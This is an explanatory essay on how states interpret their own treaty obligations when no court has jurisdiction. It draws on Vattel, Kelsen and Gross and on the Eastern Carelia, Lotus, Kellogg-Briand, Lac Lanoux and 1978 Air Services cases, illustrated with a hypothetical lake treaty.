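# Auto-interpretation: how states judge their own international obligations when no court can

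## What it means for a state to interpret its own obligations

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Treaties govern matters such as borders, trade, weapons, fishing and the treatment of refugees, and most set up no court or other body with the power to decide what they mean. When governments disagree about such a treaty, each interprets it for itself and acts on its own interpretation. International lawyers call this auto-interpretation. Nollkaemper (2016), in *Grounds for the Application of International Rules of Interpretation in National Courts*, describes it as a process as enduring as international law itself, in which the states that the law addresses also establish the facts and assess them in the light of the law.

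Inside a country, a tenant who thinks the landlord has broken the lease can take him to court without his consent. But a state that thinks its neighbour has broken a treaty can usually take the dispute to a court only if the neighbour agrees.

### Three questions in one sentence of treaty text

Suppose two states, Northland and Southland, share a lake and sign a treaty whose only operative sentence requires each party to stop pumping water from the lake when its level becomes dangerously low. After a dry summer, Southland demands that Northland stop. Northland keeps pumping and says it is fully complying with the treaty.

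The two governments may disagree about what the words mean. "Dangerously" could refer to danger for the towns that drink the water, for the ferries, or for the fish, and the lake may be low enough to kill fish long before any tap runs dry. They may disagree about what happened, with Northland's gauge showing 4.1 metres and Southland's showing 3.6. Even if they agree on both points, they may disagree about whether what happened falls under the words. Both could accept that the treaty is about drinking water and that the lake stands at 3.8 metres, yet differ over whether that level puts the drinking water at risk.

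It helps to separate these disputes because resolving one does little to resolve the others. If the negotiators had written "below 3.7 metres" instead of "dangerously low", they would have removed most of the argument about meaning, and applying the term would only require comparing two numbers. The dispute over the gauges would remain, and would probably get worse, because the outcome would now depend entirely on the readings. A finding that the facts named in a treaty condition have or have not occurred is called a determination. A treaty can define its terms very precisely and still not say who makes the determination.

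### Why no one else is automatically in charge

The classic case concerns Eastern Carelia, a Russian province next to Finland. In October 1920 the two states made peace in the Treaty of Dorpat. Finland returned two districts, Repola and Porajarvi, to Russia, and the Russian delegation put on record a declaration about autonomy for Eastern Carelia. Both states accepted that the treaty was binding, but Finland maintained that the declaration was part of the bargain and that Russia had failed to honour it. The Soviet government replied that it had made the declaration purely for information, to describe arrangements that already existed, and that Carelia was an internal affair.

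Finland took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The Council was willing to look into it if both parties agreed. Estonia passed the invitation to Moscow, which declined. In April 1923 the Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era court at The Hague, for an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question. Chicherin, the Soviet commissar for foreign affairs, telegraphed that his government would take no part in proceedings "without legal value either in substance or in form".

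The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) refused to answer the question. It considered it well established that "no State can, without its consent, be compelled to submit its disputes" to mediation, arbitration or any other peaceful settlement. A state can give that consent once and for all or for a single case. The League's members had given it by joining, but Russia was not a member and had refused several times. The Court could not avoid the rule by giving an advisory opinion, because answering the question would in substance have decided the dispute.

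The judges had a further reason, which bears directly on treaties that depend on events. They thought that whether Russia had promised anything was a question of fact about what the parties had agreed. To answer it, the Court would have had to gather evidence and perhaps hear witnesses, and it doubted that it could get enough of either with Russia absent. A state that stays away therefore withholds its consent and may also withhold the evidence a judge would need. Four judges recorded that they disagreed with the majority, without giving reasons, and the two governments kept their incompatible readings.

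The ruling has lost some of its force for advisory opinions. In 1950 the International Court of Justice, the Permanent Court's successor, gave an opinion on the obligations of Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, none of which had agreed to the proceedings. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Zoričič* objects that the consent rule follows from the sovereign equality of states and applies to advisory opinions as much as to judgments. More recently, *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle*, an essay published by the European Society of International Law, argues that the Court should have discretion over such requests rather than a duty to refuse them. The change is modest for a state that wants to avoid a judge, because the unwelcome opinion it may now face would not bind it.

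### How many states have agreed to a judge

A binding judgment from the International Court of Justice still requires the consent of the states in the dispute. All 193 members of the United Nations are parties to the Court's Statute, but a state must consent to the Court's jurisdiction separately. It can sign a special agreement that sends one particular dispute to the Court, or join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes under that treaty there. More than 300 treaties give the Court jurisdiction over various types of dispute, according to a United Nations budget document of April 2025. A state can also make a standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction under Article 36, paragraph 2, of the Statute.

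Such a declaration creates compulsory jurisdiction, the Court's power to hear a case against a state without that state consenting again to the particular case. This power is narrower than the word "compulsory" suggests. According to the International Court of Justice's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), a state that has made a declaration may in principle sue only other states that have accepted the same obligation, and in return undertakes to appear if one of them sues it.

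Seventy-five states accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026). Iceland became the seventy-fifth in February 2026. That is about 39 percent of UN members, but pairs of states are the better measure because both sides need a declaration. Seventy-five declarations connect 2,775 of 18,528 possible pairs, or about 15 percent.

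Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*, its legal adviser, Sally Langrish, cited that acceptance before the General Assembly as proof of the country's support for the Court. France withdrew its declaration accepting jurisdiction in 1974 and the United States in 1985, each during a case against it. Russia has never made one, and the United Nations list of declarations has no entry for China. So no permanent member can bring another before the Court through declarations alone. A dispute over a treaty among the great powers can go to a judge only if the treaty provides for one or the parties agree on one after the dispute arises.

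Even the figure of seventy-five overstates the system's reach, because governments attach conditions. Iceland's declaration, reproduced in the United Nations' *Iceland* (2026), applies on condition of reciprocity, lasts until Iceland gives notice of withdrawal, and keeps law-of-the-sea disputes within the limits of a separate convention. Canada went much further in August 2023 and now requires at least six months' written notice before another state starts proceedings. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards this and Canada's other reservations as an effective withdrawal. The worry is that a government with six months' warning has time to change its declaration before the case arrives.

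States also contest whether their consent covers a particular case. Nicaragua is suing Germany over its support for Israel in the Gaza war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, Nicaragua relies on both states' declarations and on a clause in the Genocide Convention. In September 2026 Germany told the judges that they had no jurisdiction, AFP reported in *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). In this case the Court can settle the disagreement, because its Statute lets it rule on its own jurisdiction.

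### Auto-interpretation and its neighbours

Auto-interpretation is a state's own reading of its obligations, and of the facts that trigger them, where no other body can decide with binding effect. It arises in the lake treaty because the negotiators did not say who should judge the water level, and no court can decide the question without both states' consent. Southland has as much right as Northland to interpret the sentence, and each will form a view of the other's compliance as well as its own.

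The words can still have a correct meaning when states interpret them for themselves. Nollkaemper quotes a British case about the Refugee Convention in which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, said that "in principle there can only be one true interpretation of a treaty", and added that in practice national courts have to find it. Auto-interpretation concerns who finds that meaning, which is usually a ministry. A Northland court that interprets a treaty is also an organ of Northland, though Nollkaemper observes that other states are more likely to accept a court's interpretation because they expect judges to be independent of the government.

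Suppose that the two governments meet in the autumn and sign a note defining "dangerously low" as below 3.7 metres. This is an authentic interpretation, a reading agreed by all the parties to a treaty, and it binds them. In *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law*, Berner (2016) describes it as an interpretation that comes from whoever made the rule and has the same legal value as the rule. She expressly distinguishes it from auto-interpretation, the one-sided interpretation of a rule by those it addresses. Authentic interpretation carries such weight because the parties "own the treaty", a phrase Berner takes from the international lawyer James Crawford. If they can amend or end the treaty, they can also decide what it means, and Berner concludes that authentic interpretation is law-making in all but name. But all the parties must agree, so a single refusal blocks it, whether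 the treaty has two parties or a hundred.

A binding ruling needs no such agreement during the dispute, because the parties gave it in advance. If the lake treaty had contained a clause sending disputes to arbitrators, Southland could have started a case in August, and both states would have had to accept the award, even if one disliked it. Berner points out that a court or tribunal holds a delegated power. It works within limits the parties set, so one can ask whether it interpreted the treaty correctly. The parties themselves are not held to that test. If arbitrators decided that the treaty's reference to danger meant danger to fish, and both governments thought this absurd, they could agree on a different meaning for the future.

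People most often confuse auto-interpretation with the self-judging clause, which is treaty wording that expressly leaves a judgement to the state concerned, such as "which it considers necessary". The lake treaty would have one if it required each party to stop pumping "when it considers the level dangerously low". With or without that wording, Northland judges the lake's level for itself, and an observer ordinarily could not tell which version was in force. But negotiators include a self-judging clause because they want the state to decide, whereas auto-interpretation is the default when they don't specify who decides.

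Under the original wording, Southland can argue that Northland is wrong because the level is dangerous, whatever Northland thinks. Under the self-judging version, the level itself is no longer the test, so Southland has to argue that Northland did not really hold the view it professed, or did not hold it in good faith. That is much harder for another state to show. If the two states later accept a court, the original wording lets the court decide for itself whether the level was dangerous. The self-judging wording assigns that judgement to Northland, and how much the court can then review is contested. A self-judging clause may also cover less than the state using it would like, since this one lets Northland assess the danger but not decide what "pumping" means.

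### Duties that bind a state that judges for itself

International law binds a state even when no court can judge it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which codifies how states make, interpret and end treaties, contains the basic duties. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Northland may therefore honestly believe that the lake is safe at 3.8 metres, but it may not move its gauge to a deeper spot so that it can keep pumping, or adopt a reading of "dangerously" that it would reject if Southland relied on it.

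Under Article 27, a state also may not invoke its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If Northland's parliament passes a statute declaring that no level above one metre is dangerous, the statute may bind every official in Northland, but Northland cannot use it to justify breaching the treaty with Southland. Nollkaemper extends the principle to national rules of interpretation, which a state cannot rely on where they lead to a result that breaches the treaty. He adds that a state may become responsible under international law when its courts misread an obligation. The state must perform the obligation according to its international meaning, and sincere reliance on a domestic judgment does not excuse a failure to do so.

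Neither article designates anyone to apply it. Northland and Southland can each hold their own view on whether Northland acted in good faith, and the consent rule applies to that question as it does to the others.

Lawyers and political thinkers hold four main views on states interpreting their own obligations. One is that each sovereign is the final judge of its own duties, since no one has the authority to correct it. In the 1950s, the international lawyer Leo Gross took the narrower view that a state's own reading is provisional and that the state acts on it at its own risk. Others stress that states read treaties within a shared practice, whose common rules in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention allow outsiders to tell a sound reading from a poor one. The fourth view is that law needs an impartial judge, and that an obligation is defective if the obliged party settles its meaning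 for itself.

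## The view that each sovereign is the judge of its own duties

The classic argument for letting each state judge its own duties is in *The Law of Nations* (1758), by the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. He reasoned that people who live without a government are free and equal, so none of them may command another, and that the same is true of nations because they have never set up a government over themselves. Vattel wrote that "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant", and that a small republic is likewise as sovereign as a large kingdom.

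Vattel derived a right to judge from this equality. Each nation alone may decide what its conscience requires, and in particular whether it can help another nation without neglecting its duties to itself. If another nation could overrule that judgement, it would be acting as a superior, which equality rules out. A nation that judges badly does wrong, but other nations must tolerate the wrong as long as it does not infringe their own rights.

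Vattel limited this freedom by sorting obligations according to whether someone else may enforce them. A nation's general duty to help others is imperfect, meaning that others may ask for help but the nation decides whether to give it. A perfect obligation gives the other side a right to compel performance. It exists where a nation owes a particular thing for a reason that does not depend on its own judgement.

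A treaty promise looks like a perfect obligation. If Northland promised to stop pumping when the lake is dangerously low, Southland can say that Northland may no longer decide the matter for itself. Northland will answer that the lake is not dangerously low, so Southland has nothing to enforce. Vattel expected such disputes. He wrote that every nation maintains that justice is on its side, and that "it does not belong to either of the parties interested", or to any other nation, to pronounce judgement. The nation in the wrong offends against its own conscience, but since it might be right, other nations cannot accuse it of breaking the laws they share.

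Under that passage, neither Northland nor Southland may impose its view on the other. Vattel therefore does not support auto-decision, the stronger claim that a state's own reading is final and binds the other parties too. He defended something closer to a standoff, in which each nation acts on its own conviction and allows that the other may be right. He thought the alternative was worse, because nations that used force to correct each other's injustices would destroy the society they live in. He did allow force against a nation that openly violates the laws of that society, but on his premises only the other nations, each for itself, can judge whether a violation is open.

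### The *Lotus* case

Vattel was concerned with who judges a state's duties. Defenders of sovereignty also draw on a case about a shipping accident for an argument about what a state may do when no rule covers its conduct.

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, a few miles off the island of Lesbos. The *Boz-Kourt* broke in two and sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The crew of the *Lotus* rescued ten others and sailed on to Constantinople. The Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. They also arrested Hassan Bey, the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*. On 15 September a criminal court in the city sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds, and gave Hassan Bey a slightly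 heavier penalty.

France protested that only a French court could try a French officer for how he had navigated a French ship. Turkey was sensitive to this claim because foreign consular courts had tried foreigners on Turkish soil under privileges known as the Capitulations, which were abolished only in the peace settlement Turkey secured at Lausanne in 1923. According to The Lausanne Project (2022), the Turkish minister Esad vowed that his country would win recognition before the Court as "an equally sovereign state". The Lausanne convention on jurisdiction left disputes of this sort to "the principles of international law", without listing any. In early September 1926 the two governments agreed to let the judges at The Hague decide what those principles were.

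France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule authorising the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. A year later the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey. The judges noted that the two governments had asked which principles Turkey had violated, not which ones entitled it to act. They also gave a broader reason, which was that the rules binding independent states come from those states' own will, expressed in treaties or generally accepted usage. They concluded: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." Lawyers call this the *Lotus* principle and usually shorten it to the maxim that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit.

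The judges still had to look for a prohibition. They accepted one exception to the presumption of freedom, which is that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule allows it. But Turkey had arrested Demons in Turkey, and his alleged negligence had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated for this purpose as Turkish territory. France pointed out that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers over collisions. The judges replied that such restraint proves a rule only if states hold back because they feel obliged to. They added that France and Germany had apparently not protested when Italian and Belgian courts heard cases of this kind. They found no prohibition and concluded that France and Turkey could each try the case.

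The votes were equal, and the Court's president, Max Huber, broke the tie. The principle had more support than the even split suggests, because one of the six dissenters, Judge Moore, disagreed only about the link between the prosecution and an article of the Turkish penal code. Loder, a former president of the Court, did attack the principle directly. He argued in his dissent that international law is mostly unwritten and rests on a general consensus, and that it is contrary to the spirit of such a law to hold that "every door is open unless it is closed". The vice-president, Weiss, agreed that Turkey had become the equal of the Western states, as it had sought to, but wrote that like them it had "no other sovereign than international law". He thus took equality to mean that a state is independent of other states but still fully subject to the law.

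### How silence and self-judgement combine

The *Lotus* judgment concerns what follows when international law has no rule on a matter, and nothing in it implies that Turkey could settle that question for itself. Both governments had agreed to let judges decide. If the judges had found a prohibition, Turkey would have been in breach regardless of what its ministers believed.

Even so, a government that combines the *Lotus* principle with the right to judge for itself can interpret away many obligations, including a future duty to halt AI development at some capability that nobody can measure exactly. Suppose that the lake treaty forbids pumping but does not mention diverting the river that feeds the lake, and that Northland diverts the river. Under the *Lotus* principle, Southland has to find a rule against this, and any doubt favours Northland's freedom to act. If no court can hear the dispute,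 Northland also decides, for its own purposes, whether the treaty really is silent or whether "pumping" covers diversion.

Defenders of the view accept this because a government that could be bound by duties it never agreed to would have little reason to sign treaties. They also argue that someone must resolve doubts about what a state owes, and if no one has authority over both sides, it is hard to see why the rival's judgment should count for more than that of the state that has to perform.

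They also have a theory of law. The English philosopher John Austin argued that sovereign states cannot be under law, because nobody above them can impose it. Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, recounts how Georg Jellinek and other German thinkers replied that states bind themselves by their own will. If consent is the only source of obligation, a state remains free wherever it has not consented. Vöhringer finds the same thinking in Huber and in Dionisio Anzilotti, the Italian lawyer who drafted the *Lotus* judgment.

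### How much the *Lotus* principle supports

Many international lawyers now disapprove of *Lotus*, and even its defenders tend to read it narrowly. Serdy (2026) thinks the Court reached the right result, but justifies it by a much more limited rule. Under that rule, when two ships collide, either ship's flag state may prosecute if at least one element of the offence occurred aboard its own ship. One can accept this rule without accepting that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. *Might contain traces of Lotus* likewise treats the famous passage as *obiter*, a remark the judges did not need for their decision.

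The judgment gives some support to the narrow reading. The judges said that even if they had adopted France's starting point, they would have had to look for a rule prohibiting the prosecution, because France would first have had to prove that its territorial principle was law. By their own account, the result did not depend on the presumption of freedom.

States that disliked the collision rule later reversed it. Under treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, only the flag state or the accused's own state may prosecute over a collision on the high seas. This does little to weaken the broader principle, because the 1927 judges had themselves described treaties as the way for states to limit the discretion that the law leaves them. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal ruled on a case in which two Indian fishermen had been shot from an Italian merchant ship. It decided that the shooting was not an incident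 of navigation, so the treaty rule did not apply, and that India and Italy both had jurisdiction. Serdy thinks this implicitly confirmed the *Lotus* reasoning.

He also warns against a common misuse of the principle. A state that finds no rule against an act does not thereby gain a positive right to do it, and certainly not immunity from other rules the act may break. Northland may be free under the lake treaty to divert the river and still be liable if the diversion violates a separate duty not to flood Southland's farms.

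Vöhringer, too, would keep the presumption and discard much of the theory behind it. A rule of customary law can bind a state that never accepted it. Peremptory norms, such as the ban on torture, bind every state, and no treaty can override them. On Vöhringer's account, conduct remains lawful unless some rule prohibits it, but prohibitions now have sources other than the state's own consent. So when a government judges its own case, its legal adviser can no longer check only the treaties it has signed.

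Judge Bruno Simma of the International Court of Justice also wanted to give up the presumption. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". The majority looked only for a rule prohibiting the declaration and answered in July 2010 that it had not violated international law. In *Declaration of Judge Simma*, Simma (2010) agreed with the answer but described the approach as "an old, tired view of international law". He pointed out that an act no rule forbids may be tolerated, permissible or desirable, and that a court cannot tell which if it asks only about prohibitions. He added that international law might be deliberately neutral on some matters. According to *Not liking Lotus in Kosovo* (2010), the majority's 44-page opinion never cites *Lotus*, and among the judges who wrote separately, only Simma discussed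 it.

If Simma is right, a government cannot conclude that it is entitled to do something just because nothing forbids it. It can say only that the law does not forbid the act, which leaves other states more room to object. But his criticism does not address who judges. A government with no court over it would still decide for itself whether its conduct was forbidden, tolerated or desirable, and would have more to decide than before.

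### Reading obligations lightly

Many treaty disputes are about unclear wording, which the *Lotus* principle does not directly address. Defenders of sovereignty have a companion maxim for these disputes, *in dubio mitius* ("in doubt, more mildly"). If a term has two plausible meanings, the interpreter should choose the one that burdens the bound state less. "Dangerously low" would then refer only to a danger to drinking water, and Northland could go on pumping while the fish died. The rationale is that sovereign states do not give up their freedom by accident, and that Southland could have asked for a clause about fish if it wanted to protect them.

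But a treaty has more than one party. A mild reading leaves Northland water that Southland, which is just as sovereign, thought it had secured. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625) that a promise needs some outward mark of its meaning, because people could otherwise escape their engagements by fixing their own interpretation on their words. He concluded that whoever receives the promise may insist on what a fair interpretation of it requires. The British judge Lord McNair, in *The Law of Treaties* (1986), had reservations about the usefulness of interpretive maxims and presumptions in general.

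The International Court of Justice (2009) considered the restrictive reading of treaty rights in a dispute over the San Juan, a river under Nicaraguan sovereignty. An 1858 treaty lets Costa Rica navigate it freely *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would confine the right to boats carrying goods. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce", which can include carrying paying passengers. Nicaragua also argued that the judges should read the right narrowly because it limited Nicaraguan sovereignty.

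The judges of the International Court of Justice agreed that limits on a state's sovereignty over its territory should not be presumed, but they held that the general rules of interpretation apply to such a limit once the parties have written it into a treaty. They also did not find that the negotiators of the 1858 treaty had ranked Nicaragua's sovereignty above Costa Rica's navigation. They adopted Costa Rica's translation. They unanimously found that Costa Rica has a right of free navigation, according to the court's press release, *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009).

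So a state does not have to prove that it is free to act, but sovereignty is no longer a good argument for a narrow reading of a clause the state has signed, at least before this court. A government that interprets its own treaty without a court can still arrive at the narrow reading, but it has to defend that reading from the treaty's text and purpose, and the other party can respond on the same basis.

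### Self-defence and the Kellogg-Briand Pact

The boldest official claim by a state to judge its own duties dates from the negotiations over the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the August 1928 treaty in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, wanted the treaty to state an exception for self-defence, but the US Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, preferred to leave it implied. Kellogg explained why in a speech to American international lawyers in April 1928 and, as Borchard (1929) describes, put the explanation into a diplomatic note of 23 June.

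*Mr. Atherton to Sir Austen Chamberlain* (Atherton, 1928), the version sent to the British government, sets out Kellogg's position in full. Kellogg held that every nation is free "regardless of treaty provisions" to defend its territory, and that "it alone is competent to decide" whether circumstances require war in self-defence. If it has a good case, he argued, the world will applaud. He did not want the treaty to define self-defence, because an unscrupulous government could too easily "mould events to accord with an agreed definition".

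That worry is reasonable, because a treaty that allowed war only after an attack on a border post would give an aggressor a motive to stage one. But leaving the term undefined does not stop the same aggressor from calling its war defensive, and it makes the claim harder to refute. Some people saw this drawback at once. *Peace Pact*, a newspaper report from June 1928, quotes Sir Frederick Pollock, an English judge, who asked whether Kellogg had considered that implied exceptions may turn out wider than express ones. The legal historian Kirsten Sellars calls the American reservation "swingeing".

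Writers still disagree about the legal status of such statements. Takó (2023) examines whether they were reservations, which change what a state has agreed to, or interpretative declarations, which explain how it understands the agreement. The statements did not deter governments, including those of Germany, Italy and Japan, from joining the Pact. The US Senate approved it with one vote against, and its Foreign Relations Committee noted that the treaty did not prevent war in self-defence, according to Gustavus Quarterly's *Focus In/On*.

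The claim came before a court after the Second World War, when the Allies tried German leaders at Nuremberg for, among other crimes, waging aggressive war. The defence argued that Germany had invaded Norway in April 1940 to prevent an Allied landing. It added that, under the reservations of 1928, Germany alone could decide whether preventive action was necessary, and that its judgement was conclusive.

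The judges rejected both arguments, according to the text of the judgment on the history website PHDN. They accepted that the Allies had planned to occupy Norwegian harbours and airports, but found that Germany had invaded to gain bases for attacking Britain and France. The German naval staff wrote in its diary on 23 March that it expected no large British move into Norwegian waters at that time. On Germany's right to decide, the judges held that whether a supposedly defensive action was in fact aggressive "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication" if anyone is ever to enforce international law.

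The judges' reasoning on the second point is brief. They argued that nobody can enforce a ban on aggressive war if only the state that uses force can assess its claim of self-defence. They did not examine the wording of the 1928 statements or explain how states that had kept the decision for themselves came to lose it. A defender of Kellogg's position could reply that some signatories had wanted a ban nobody could enforce, and that the judges came from the victorious powers, one of which had made the same claim for itself in 1928.

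But Kellogg's own note weakens this reply. He expected the world to applaud a nation with a good case, which implies that a nation can have a bad one. If a war were defensive simply because the government waging it had decided so, the world would have nothing to assess. Kellogg's position makes much more sense as a claim about who decides at the moment of danger than as a claim that the decision cannot be wrong.

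The Nuremberg judges left room for the first of these claims. They required adjudication only "ultimately", so a government that believes it is under attack need not wait for a court. Vattel's premise also stands, because equal states still have no common superior unless they create one. If a treaty names no judge, each government must decide for itself what it owes, and its neighbour's opinion does not bind it. Even Hersch Lauterpacht, who held that law needs an impartial judge, accepted that a state decides in the first instance whether to defend itself. He rejected the claim that this decision is final, which neither Vattel nor the *Lotus* judgment supports. No court could stop Germany from deciding in April 1940 that it was acting in self-defence, but the Nuremberg judges later reviewed that decision and found that it was wrong.

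## The view that a state's own reading is provisional and made at its own risk

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen agreed with Vattel that states have no common superior. But while Vattel held that a nation judges for itself because it is free, Kelsen held that it does so because international law has nobody else to judge. When Southland concludes that Northland has broken the lake treaty, it does what a court would do inside a country. Kelsen thought it acts as an organ of the law, a body whose acts count as acts of the legal system.

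### States as organs of the law

Kelsen saw law as a coercive order that attaches sanctions to wrongs. According to Weiler and Haltern's *Judicial Kompetenz-Kompetenz* (1996), his 1952 treatise called national law relatively centralised and international law relatively decentralised. Inside a country, specialised officials establish that someone has done wrong and carry out the sanction. General international law has no such officials, so the injured state has to do both. Kelsen compared this to a society without courts, in which the family of a murdered man lawfully avenges him. He did not think the arrangement had to last, since states could create tribunals and enforcement agencies by treaty and were increasingly doing so.

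The Swiss lawyer Paul Guggenheim (1953) defended this view in *What Is Positive International Law?* Critics objected that if no court can review what a government does in the name of the law, nothing compels the government to apply the law correctly, and one can only appeal to its conscience. Guggenheim replied that these critics believed in "facts in themselves", as if an act were legal or illegal before any organ had decided so. In his view, a fact has legal significance only once an organ establishes it through a legal procedure, and whoever applies a general rule to a case puts some of their own values into the result.

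That reply works well enough when there is only one organ, but at the lake there are two. Southland finds that the level is dangerously low, and Northland, which is equally an organ of the law, finds that it is not. A national legal system would send the conflict to a higher court. If each government's finding establishes the facts, the lake is both dangerously low and not, and Kelsen's theory offers no obvious way to choose between the two findings.

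### A right to interpret without a right to decide

Leo Gross took up this problem in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation* (1953), published in the same volume of essays on Kelsen. He traced it to the lack of any authority with general power to declare what the law is, how it applies to a situation and what sanction should follow. Where no such authority exists and the states cannot agree, each has a right to interpret the law for itself, which Gross called auto-interpretation. But he denied that a state's interpretation is a decision, and in the passages that Weiler and Haltern reproduce, he describes it as "neither final nor binding upon the other parties".

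Gross reasoned that because two states make a bilateral treaty together, and neither could make it alone, the pair forms a single "composite organ" with the power to settle what the treaty means. They may also give that power to a tribunal. If one party could settle the meaning by itself, it would be creating a rule for the other and so placing the other under its jurisdiction, which the equality of states rules out. The same argument applies to a treaty with a hundred parties, where the composite organ has a hundred members.

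So the equality of nations, which Vattel used to show that no nation may overrule another's judgement, also means that no nation's judgement binds another. Neither Northland nor Southland has to accept the other's view of the water level. Their opposed readings have equal legal status until the governments agree or a tribunal rules. Gross conceded that we may never learn which reading was correct, and that a controversy "may remain unsettled forever or for a long time".

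Auto-interpretation differs from auto-decision, in which one state's reading binds everyone. Gross thought that a state does not gain the right to decide a question just because there is no procedure for settling it. If Northland keeps pumping all summer and nobody stops it, it may appear to have decided the question, but Southland keeps its claim. Southland can repeat the claim in five years, bargain with it, or put it to arbitrators if Northland ever agrees to them, and Northland cannot answer that its own view had already settled the matter.

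The distinction became a standard reference. Watson (1977), in *Autointerpretation, Competence, and the Continuing Validity of Article 2(7)*, an article on the United Nations Charter, directs readers to Gross for a thorough analysis of it. Schilling cited Gross to support the claim that each member state of the European Community should have the last word on how much power it had given away. Weiler and Haltern replied that Gross was writing about treaties that had no court to interpret them, whereas the Community's members had created a court with power to annul measures that went beyond the Community's competence. If a member could bring such a case, lose, and then follow its own reading anyway, it would be playing "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". A government can defy the court in practice, but it then breaks the law. They admit that a ruling outside the court's powers would be a hard case,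 but add that states which accept a court accept the risk of losing.

That seems right as an account of treaties with courts. Weiler and Haltern are less convincing when they claim that Gross avoided giving auto-interpretation any normative value, and that it is just an inevitable fact where no one has set up a procedure. In the passages they quote, he repeatedly calls it a right. If Northland has a right to interpret the treaty, Southland can complain that Northland's view is wrong, but not that Northland formed one and acted on it. If auto-interpretation is only what happens when no judge is available, Southland has a better case for demanding that the pumps stop while the two governments talk. Weiler and Haltern also cite Dan Ciobanu, who in 1975 defended a similar "right of last resort" for members of international organisations, but acknowledged that writers did not unanimously, and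 perhaps not even generally, support the right of auto-interpretation.

### The *Jaworzina* opinion and the power to settle a meaning

Gross's composite organ has a parallel in an earlier frontier dispute. In July 1920 the Conference of Ambassadors, a body of the Allied powers, drew a line between Poland and Czechoslovakia through districts that both claimed. The two governments later disagreed about whether this decision had settled the frontier near Jaworzina, a village in the Tatra mountains. The Council of the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, which advised in December 1923 that the 1920 decision was definitive, subject to the modifications it provided for.

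The judges reasoned that the right to interpret a legal rule authoritatively belongs only to "the person or body who has power to modify or suppress it", a principle lawyers still quote. The rule in that case came from a conference, but the principle extends easily to treaties. Because Northland cannot amend the lake treaty by itself, it has no right to interpret it authoritatively alone.

Northland's right to leave the treaty on six months' notice lets it end its obligation, but not settle what the obligation means. Leaving affects only what Northland owes afterwards. The two governments are arguing about what it owed last August, which withdrawal cannot change.

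### *Lac Lanoux* and the freedom to carry on

The *Jaworzina* principle identifies who can settle a disagreement about meaning, but not what a state may do while the disagreement lasts. An arbitral tribunal considered that question in 1957, in a dispute that resembles the one between Northland and Southland.

Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees. Its water runs into the river Carol, which crosses into Spain, where farmers use it for irrigation. France wanted to divert the water towards the river Ariège to generate electricity, and to return an equal quantity to the Carol through a tunnel before Spanish users needed it. Spain maintained that a boundary treaty of 1866 and an additional act barred France from going ahead without Spanish agreement. The two states took the dispute to a tribunal under their arbitration treaty.

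The arbitrators found for France. A duty to obtain Spain's agreement first would have given Spain a veto over works on French territory, and they would not infer such a duty without clear evidence that France had accepted it. France still had to consult Spain in good faith and give reasonable weight to Spanish interests. It could not negotiate just for show, for example by routinely refusing to consider Spanish proposals.

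The tribunal said in passing that each state in a dispute like this one has to assess, reasonably and in good faith, the facts and rules that may bring it into conflict with another. The other state may assess them differently. Neither has to suspend the exercise of its powers merely because the other objects, unless it has promised to do so. But if a state goes ahead and is later shown to have exceeded its rights, it will be responsible for the breach.

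This is largely why a state is said to act at its own risk. Suppose arbitrators rule in the spring that the lake was already dangerously low in August. Northland's duty to stop pumping then dates from August, because a ruling on what a treaty means ordinarily determines what it meant all along. Northland may owe compensation for seven months of pumping, even though it honestly believed it was complying. But it has had the water in the meantime. Under *Lac Lanoux*, the objecting state must bear the delay, and if money cannot repair the damage, a later finding of responsibility may help it little.

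### Pan Am's change of aircraft in London

In *Lac Lanoux*, Spain objected and went to arbitration. In 1978 the United States objected to a French reading of a treaty and also retaliated. The arbitral award in that dispute, published by the United Nations as *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), contains the best-known judicial statement of the view that states interpret their obligations for themselves.

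The 1946 agreement governed flights between the two countries. In 1960 the governments added two routes, one for American airlines from the West Coast to Paris via London, and one for French airlines to Los Angeles via Montreal. Pan American World Airways, or Pan Am, flew the London route on and off until March 1975.

On 20 February 1978 Pan Am told the French aviation authority that it would resume the service on 1 May, with six flights a week in each direction. Passengers would cross the Atlantic in a Boeing 747 and change in London to a smaller Boeing 727 for the last leg. Airlines call this a change of gauge. The agreement allowed such changes, on conditions, in French or US territory, but did not mention changes in a third country.

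On 14 March the French authority refused to approve the plan, because London was in a third country. The American embassy asked the foreign ministry to reconsider, and diplomatic exchanges followed without result. Pan Am flew anyway, and on 1 and 2 May the French police only wrote reports of the flights, which they considered unlawful. On 3 May they surrounded the 727 when it landed at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without letting anyone off. Pan Am then suspended the service.

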